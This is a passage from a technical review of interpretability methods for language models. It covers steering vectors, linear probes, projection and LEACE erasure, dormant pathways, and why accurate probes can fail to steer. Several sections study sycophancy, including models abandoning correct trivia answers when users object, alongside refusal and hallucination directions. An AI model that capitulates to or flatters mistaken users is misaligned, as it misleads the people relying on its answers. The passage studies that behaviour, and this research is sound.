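In the fourth case, one of the two ways of scoring Qwen's answers, the effect looked like a real preference for facts, but it didn't carry over to free text. When three people rated the models' written answers, steering made Qwen state the correct fact only 1.6 percentage points more often to mistaken users. The other model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, had failed with both scoring methods, yet steering made it state the correct fact 17.2 points more often to mistaken users and 3.1 points more often to correct ones. So the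 interpretation of the vector depended on how the researchers measured its effect.

Raj also replaced multiple-choice answers with free text, which another language model rated from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. For sycophancy, the average rating was 1.35 with steering away from the behaviour, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the average from 1.86 to about 2.08, so the vector no longer controlled the behaviour.

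The change of topic is unlikely to be the main reason, because the hallucination vector moved answers in the intended direction in seven of eight conditions on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, which Raj had not used to build or tune the vectors. The vector may have captured something about choosing between two given answers that matters less when the model writes its own. The ratings cover only 24 prompts per behaviour, and Raj didn't check them against human judgments.

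### Deleting a direction

All these controls add vectors to the activations. A vector that passes them might still work by pushing the activations to values they don't take in ordinary use. A removal test deletes the activations' component along a direction and checks whether the model's ordinary behaviour changes.

If *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, projection removal replaces each activation *h* with

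*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*.

Every activation then has a component of zero along *u*, so the later layers can't use differences along it. But zero may be an unusual value. Suppose the component is normally about 10 and varies by only 1. Setting it to zero then shifts every activation by −10*u*, which amounts to steering hard in the opposite direction. Replacing the component with its average value *m* avoids this:

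*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u* − *m*)*u*.

A removal test also needs controls. Activations may vary much more along the chosen direction than along a random one, and deleting the chosen direction would then remove more information of every kind. A fairer comparison is to delete a direction along which the activations vary about as much but the classes don't differ.

### Which direction removes the label?

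Deleting an accurate probe's direction doesn't usually remove the information the probe detects. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that some linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the two classes have different average activations. The "only if" part also follows from EleutherAI's theorem, since no probe can have a positive dot product with Δ*μ* if Δ*μ* is zero.

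Projecting out the mean difference Δ*μ* makes the class averages equal, so it removes all the linearly available information about the label from the data used to compute Δ*μ*. Projecting out probe weights *w* leaves a mean difference of length |Δ*μ*| sin *φ*, where *φ* is the angle between *w* and Δ*μ*. When *φ* is 70 degrees, 94% of the original length remains.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the mean difference is (2, 0) and the best probe direction is (1, −0.8), with an AUROC of 0.99. After projecting out the probe direction, a new probe trained on what is left still reaches an AUROC of about 0.75. After projecting out the mean difference, only the second entry is left, and its AUROC is 0.5. Some erasure methods train and remove one probe after another because removing a single probe direction can leave class information behind.

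Projecting out the mean difference changes the activations more than necessary. LEACE finds the smallest average squared change, among linear edits with a constant shift, that makes the class averages equal. For two classes, its formula simplifies to

*h*′ = *h* − [*w*·(*h* − *μ*) / (*w*·Δ*μ*)] Δ*μ*,

where *w* = *Σ*⁻¹Δ*μ* is the discriminant and *μ* is the average of all the activations. The discriminant determines how much to subtract, and the mean difference determines the direction. These are the same two roles that Haufe and colleagues gave to filters and patterns in brain recordings. In the two-dimensional example with equally large classes, the average squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for projecting out the mean difference.

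Erasing information successfully doesn't show that the model uses it. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that erasing a correctness direction reduced the AUROC of probes to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models, and concludes that the direction is necessary for detection. But erasure counts as successful when linear probes fail, so the result would be the same in a model whose outputs never depended on the direction. To find out whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers have to run the model from the edited activations and compare its answers with those it gives without the edit.

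### Removing the concept and the confound together

Even a removal test on behaviour can't separate the concept from a confound if both are in the removed vector. In the two-template example, true statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (0, 0), where the first number is truth and the second is the template. Projecting out (1, 1) moves both to (0, 0), so a model stops distinguishing the two sets whether it depends on truth, the template or both. The test shows that ordinary behaviour depends on something in the removed vector, which steering alone doesn't establish, but it doesn't show which part.

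Removal can help when the vector consists mostly of a confound that the model doesn't use. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 3), with one unit of truth and three of template, and the output depends only on truth. Adding the vector still raises truth by a full unit. But removing its direction leaves 90% of the difference in truth between true and false statements that share a template, so the model behaves almost normally. A strong steering effect with a weak removal effect is therefore a reason to suspect an unused confound, but this comparison can't detect a confound that the model does use.

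In an online forum post from April 2026, an independent researcher reported that detection, steering and removal tests can give different results. In a Llama 3 model, both the mean difference and the logistic-regression weights detected sycophancy and steered it. Removing the mean difference made the model less sycophantic, but removing the logistic-regression direction had no measurable effect.

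Removing the logistic direction may have no effect because the direction makes a wide angle with the mean difference. Removal then leaves most of the difference between the classes, and the model may use what remains. Steering with the logistic direction can still work, because a strong enough push moves the activation far along the mean difference even if the two directions overlap only slightly. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses the information that the probe detects.

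The experiments covered only four model families and two behaviours, sycophancy and refusal. The direction that removed refusal varied from model to model, and in one model neither direction removed it reliably. The researcher also proposed using a cosine threshold to choose which direction to remove. The threshold came from the same results the rule was used to explain, so it needs testing on other models and behaviours.

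### Compensation and dormant pathways

A removal test can leave behaviour unchanged even if the model normally uses the deleted information. Deleting a direction at one layer and token leaves the same information at other tokens, and later attention heads can copy it back. Later layers may also recompute it from parts of the activation that the removal didn't touch.

After deleting a direction, researchers can check for compensation by testing whether a probe can recover the label at later layers. They can also delete the direction at every later layer and token, but the more they delete, the harder it is to tell a specific loss from general damage. If behaviour changes despite some compensation, the test has probably underestimated the direction's importance.

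Interventions can also make an unused direction look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, examined experiments that replace an activation's component along a direction with the component from another text. They warn that this can change the output through a dormant pathway, which doesn't carry the information in ordinary use.

Suppose, for example, that the first entry of an activation is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, but the later layers ignore it. The second entry strongly affects the output, but it is 0 for every ordinary statement. True statements then lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (0, 0). Copying the component along (1, 1) from a true statement into a false one moves the false one to (0.5, 0.5). This changes the output because the second entry is no longer 0, even though the model never used that entry to distinguish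 true statements from false ones. Copying either entry alone would not change the output.

Projection removal has the same problem. Deleting the component along (1, 1) moves the true statement from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and leaves the false one at (0, 0). The output changes only for true statements, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model needs this direction to recognise truth. Steering along (1, 1) would also change the output, so both tests can support the same wrong conclusion.

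In this example, the mean difference is (1, 0), and neither adding nor removing it affects the output. The danger is greater for directions that researchers find by searching for a large intervention effect, since the search favors any contribution from the second entry. Probe weights can also include entries in which the classes don't differ, as the two-dimensional discriminant did. To check, researchers can split the direction into the part along Δ*μ* and the part perpendicular to it, and test each separately. If most of the effect comes from the perpendicular part, the direction may affect the output through a property on which the classes in the contrast data don't differ.

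## What follows when an accurate probe fails to steer?

If steering along an accurate probe's direction changes nothing, the model may still use what the probe detects. The failure shows only that the researchers' measure found no effect on the prompts, and at the layers and strengths, they tried. This is much weaker evidence than a success, because one clear effect is enough to show that the direction can influence the output.

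A failure to steer is strong evidence that a model doesn't use the probed information only if steering would probably have worked had the model used it. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the model does or doesn't use the information. If the model does, steering has a 50% chance of showing a clear effect, because the direction or the settings may be wrong. If it doesn't, the chance is 5%. A clear effect then raises the probability of use from 50% to 91%, but a failure lowers it only to 34%. If steering had a 95% chance of detecting real use, a failure would lower the probability to 5%.

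### Five causes of failure

| Possible cause | Further test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the information | Remove the mean difference at the probe's layer and all later ones | The behaviour stays the same |
| The probe points away from the direction the model uses | Steer with the mean difference, or with a direction trained by interventions, at equal side effects | These directions change the output |
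| The layer or strength is wrong | Try other layers and strengths, then confirm the best on new texts | The same method works at another setting |
| The effect is nonlinear, so no fixed vector suits every text | Train an edit that depends on the activation | The trained edit works where fixed vectors fail |
| The output measure is insensitive | Measure answer probabilities as well as final answers | The probabilities move but the answers don't |

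Checking the output measure first makes sense, because an insensitive measure would make the other tests unreliable too. For example, if steering raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 40% but a wrong answer still has 45%, the model's accuracy doesn't change even though steering had a large effect.

An average can also hide an effect that differs between texts. If steering raises the correct answer's probability by 30 percentage points on half the questions and lowers it by 30 on the other half, the average change is zero. Researchers can repeat the steering to check whether the same questions improve each time.

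### Medical errors that steering didn't correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's errors on multiple-choice medical questions. The model answered each training question ten times, reasoning step by step. If at least six answers were correct, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking". Liu also required a labelled answer to exceed 200 tokens, but over 99% of wrong answers did, so in practice "overthinking" means an error on a question the model usually gets right.

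The probe that separates these errors from other errors isn't very accurate. Its plain accuracy is 71.6%, according to the body of the paper, and always guessing "other" would score 66.7%. Its balanced accuracy is 62.3%, although the abstract describes the 71.6% figure as balanced. A second probe, which separates overthinking errors from correct answers, reached 81.5%.

Liu tested 29 ways of adding fixed vectors, including mean differences and probe weights, on up to 1,273 new questions. None reliably raised accuracy. Steering with the mean difference for the type of error the model seemed to be making changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering with the weights of the 81.5% probe gave a statistically unclear gain of 1.5 points at one strength and a loss of 3.8 points at twice that strength.

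The pushes were strong enough to change answers. The mean-difference vectors corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers and made 17.4% of the right ones wrong. Each group was about 11% of all questions, so the changes cancelled out. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because Liu sampled the answers with some randomness and the model's unsteered accuracy varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs.

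A fixed vector may be unable to correct wrong answers because it adds the same thing on every question, while the correct option changes. Even a vector that perfectly represented "this answer is wrong" wouldn't contain the right answer. Liu also took the activations at the last token of the finished response, where a probe can detect the consequences of a mistake. A probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4% just before the response began.

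Liu tested steering at a lower sampling temperature (less randomness) than the one used to generate the training answers. The model mostly gets the "overthinking" questions right at that lower temperature, so there were fewer errors to correct. But steering at the original temperature lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on 300 questions, so the temperature mismatch alone doesn't explain the failure.

Removing the mean difference at one layer lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. In a smaller test, removing ten random directions changed it by +0.3 on average, and none did as much damage. This is some evidence against the idea that the model doesn't use the direction at all. But Liu set the component to zero rather than to its average, and didn't match the random directions for variance. (The abstract calls this removal LEACE, but it was the simpler projection.)

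A small neural network that edited each activation according to its current value raised accuracy by 2.8 points (*p* = 0.025). It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. Liu takes this as preliminary evidence that nonlinear edits can succeed where fixed vectors fail. The gain could also come from adapting the edit to each activation, which a linear edit can do too. Testing a trained linear edit would distinguish between these explanations.

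Liu attributes the failure to overlap between the overthinking direction and computation the model needs. Only 12% of the overthinking direction's squared length lies outside the average direction for three types of error, compared with 99.9% for a refusal direction that steered successfully. This comparison can't predict steering, because the average didn't include refusal and a random direction would also score close to 100%.

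Liu used the refusal vector to check that the steering code worked. It raised refusals from 4 to at most 9 out of 50 borderline requests. But refusing is a much simpler change than correcting a chain of medical reasoning, and Liu steered refusal at later layers. With the same code, a truthfulness vector produced no statistically clear gain on TruthfulQA, so the set-up may not be very sensitive to changes in answer accuracy.

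A probe that fails to steer can still be useful. Liu trained another probe to predict whether an answer was correct, and it had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions. Discarding the 40% of answers with the lowest scores raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

### Speech recognition

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tested whether probe accuracy could help choose a layer for steering. They trained probes for speakers' sex, age and accent at every layer of three speech recognition models. They then steered recordings from a group with more transcription errors towards a group with fewer, and measured the word error rate.

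The rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and steering benefit was 0.0041 for sex in Whisper and 0.6430 for age in HuBERT. In Whisper, the probe was best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. In HuBERT, the probe was best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. Both results come from steering with mean differences.

Bourrel and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy isn't a general guide to the right layer to steer. But Whisper also had a much smaller gap to correct than HuBERT. Its error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points, whereas HuBERT's for teenagers and people in their forties differed by 9.87. With such a small gap, the ranking of Whisper's layers may be mostly noise, which would push the correlation towards zero even if probe accuracy did indicate the right layer.

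The researchers also tracked how far the effect of steering persisted through the model's layers, which helps to separate causes of failure. In Wav2Vec2, they steered recordings of men along a probe direction towards "female". At the next layer, steering raised the share that a probe classified as female from 8.09% to 99.87%. The effect had largely faded by the last layer, where the share was 40.56%, compared with 39.67% without steering. The word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

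In one Whisper experiment, the effect of steering lasted through the final encoder layer, where 96.53% of recordings were assigned to the target sex, up from 5.13% without steering. Yet the word error rate fell by only 0.24 points. Steering at a later layer may help when the effect fades, but it wouldn't help here. The transcription may depend very little on this direction, even if the direction represents the speaker's sex well. Word error rate is therefore a poor test of what the direction represents, though it is a reasonable measure for anyone trying to make the system fairer.

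Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 promising or informative settings from a wider search. Nine produced statistically clear reductions in errors, but all were smaller than 0.7 points. The largest, for Spanish speakers in HuBERT, closed about 8% of the gap with English speakers and came from only 36 recordings.

### Is there an accuracy threshold?

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, described earlier, suggests that a probe's accuracy predicts whether the model uses the probe's direction. In that study, a user objects to a model's correct answer to a trivia question, and the model either keeps its answer or switches to a wrong one. The direction is the mean difference between the two outcomes on the same questions. The researchers removed this direction but didn't try adding it.

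| Model | AUROC | Change in flip rate after removal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the last interval excludes zero, but the first includes a drop of 4.8 points. If we treat the experiments as independent, the two Qwen results differ by 2.7 points, plus or minus about 5.4, so the 0.632 direction may matter as much as the 0.778 one. The Llama result differs clearly from the Qwen2.5-7B result, by 6.2 points, plus or minus about 4.9. However, Llama produced repetitive text in 13% of its responses in this experiment, both with and without the removal.

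The scores may also partly reflect the wording of the objections. Each question appeared once with each of four types of objection, such as simple doubt or an appeal to an expert, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer, which have barely begun to process the text, separated flips from holds better than their shuffled-label thresholds. The researchers later built a separate direction from each type of objection. These directions had positive cosines with one another, so wording is unlikely to explain everything, but in Qwen2.5-7B the cosines were as low as 0.10.

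### Predicting success from the output words

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, offers a test that researchers can run before steering. Billa scores activations from earlier layers against the tokens' output vectors, as the model does with its final activation, and counts how often the correct answer comes out on top. This technique is called the logit lens. If a steering vector *v* reached the output unchanged, adding *αv* would change the score of token *y* by roughly

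*α* *v*·*γ*(*y*),

where *γ*(*y*) is the token's output vector. Steering should then work best at layers where the concept already lines up with the output vectors of the answers.

Billa used mean differences to steer 24 concepts, each with two possible one-token answers. In five models, the rank correlation between a concept's best logit-lens accuracy and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, but 0.84 to 0.93 in three others. An earlier comparison of concepts with different prompt formats and numbers of answers found no clear correlation, so logit-lens accuracy may predict steering less well for the varied concepts that researchers usually study.

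In Gemma-2-2B, a trained logistic probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect on the target answer. In another test, Billa tried to make the model answer "Paris" where London was correct. The same steering method worked at layer 22 of 26 but had no effect at layer 13.

Two concepts didn't fit the pattern. For odd and even numbers, logit-lens accuracy reached 0.27, but steering had almost no effect because the vector didn't point towards the word "odd". For gender, the vector did point towards "she", but steering raised its probability by only 0.012. Billa attributes this small increase to a starting probability of about 0.4, but that leaves plenty of room for a larger one.

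Steering can still work at layers where the logit-lens score is low. In Billa's main experiments, logit-lens accuracy was zero for the first 70% to 80% of the layers, but Marks and Tegmark's truth vectors had large effects when Bayat Makou and colleagues added them at layers 8 to 14 of a 40-layer model. Later layers can turn an early intervention into a change of answer that the logit lens can't detect at the layer where the vector is added.

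The test also favours vectors that directly raise the probability of an answer word. The vector that made a small Llama model output "contradiction" could easily pass it without improving the model's reasoning.

### Agreement between pairs

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for a predictor of unreliable steering in the contrast data, using 36 sets of two-option questions about behaviour and personality. For each question, Braun subtracted the Llama-2-7B-Chat activation for one answer from the activation for the other, then measured the cosine between this difference and the mean difference over all questions.

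If a pair's difference is Δ*μ* plus a remainder *r* perpendicular to it, the cosine is

|Δ*μ*| / √(|Δ*μ*|² + |*r*|²).

The cosine is 0.71 when the remainder is as long as Δ*μ* and 0.32 when it is three times as long. Braun found that sets with higher average cosines had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. This fits the idea that a fixed vector works poorly when different texts need different changes.

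However, high agreement doesn't rule out a confound. In the two-template example, every pair differs by exactly (1, 1), so the average cosine is 1 whether the model responds to truth or to the template.

Steering also worked better when the two classes overlapped less along the mean difference. In poorly steerable sets, the classes overlapped heavily along that direction but hardly at all along the logistic-regression and discriminant directions. However, Braun measured this separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers. Each activation has about four thousand entries, so the classifiers would have separated so few examples almost perfectly even if they were inaccurate on new ones. These sets may therefore not be cases of accurate probes with poor steering vectors.

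Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Better prompts may therefore not help when a behaviour steers poorly. But all seven kinds shared a test format, and the same pattern could appear if that test were poor at detecting changes in some behaviours.

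### Stronger steering from a narrower direction

One direction can have a larger steering effect than another and still be a worse representation of the concept. In the 2026 truthfulness-spectrum study, domain-specific truth directions, which apply mainly to one kind of statement, steered better than domain-general ones, which apply across many kinds.

For example, suppose a model's answers about geography depend on two perpendicular directions, one shared by all subjects and one specific to geography. A push of length 1 has an effect of 0.6 on geography answers along the shared direction and 0.8 along the specific one. If chemistry answers depend on the shared direction and a different specific direction, the same two pushes have effects of 0.6 and 0 on chemistry answers.

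A researcher who tested only geography would choose the geography-specific direction, and might call it "truth" because it had the larger effect. If that direction then failed on chemistry, this wouldn't show that the model has no general truth direction, since the shared one works on both subjects. If false statements in both subjects also sound less familiar, even the shared direction could represent familiarity rather than truth.
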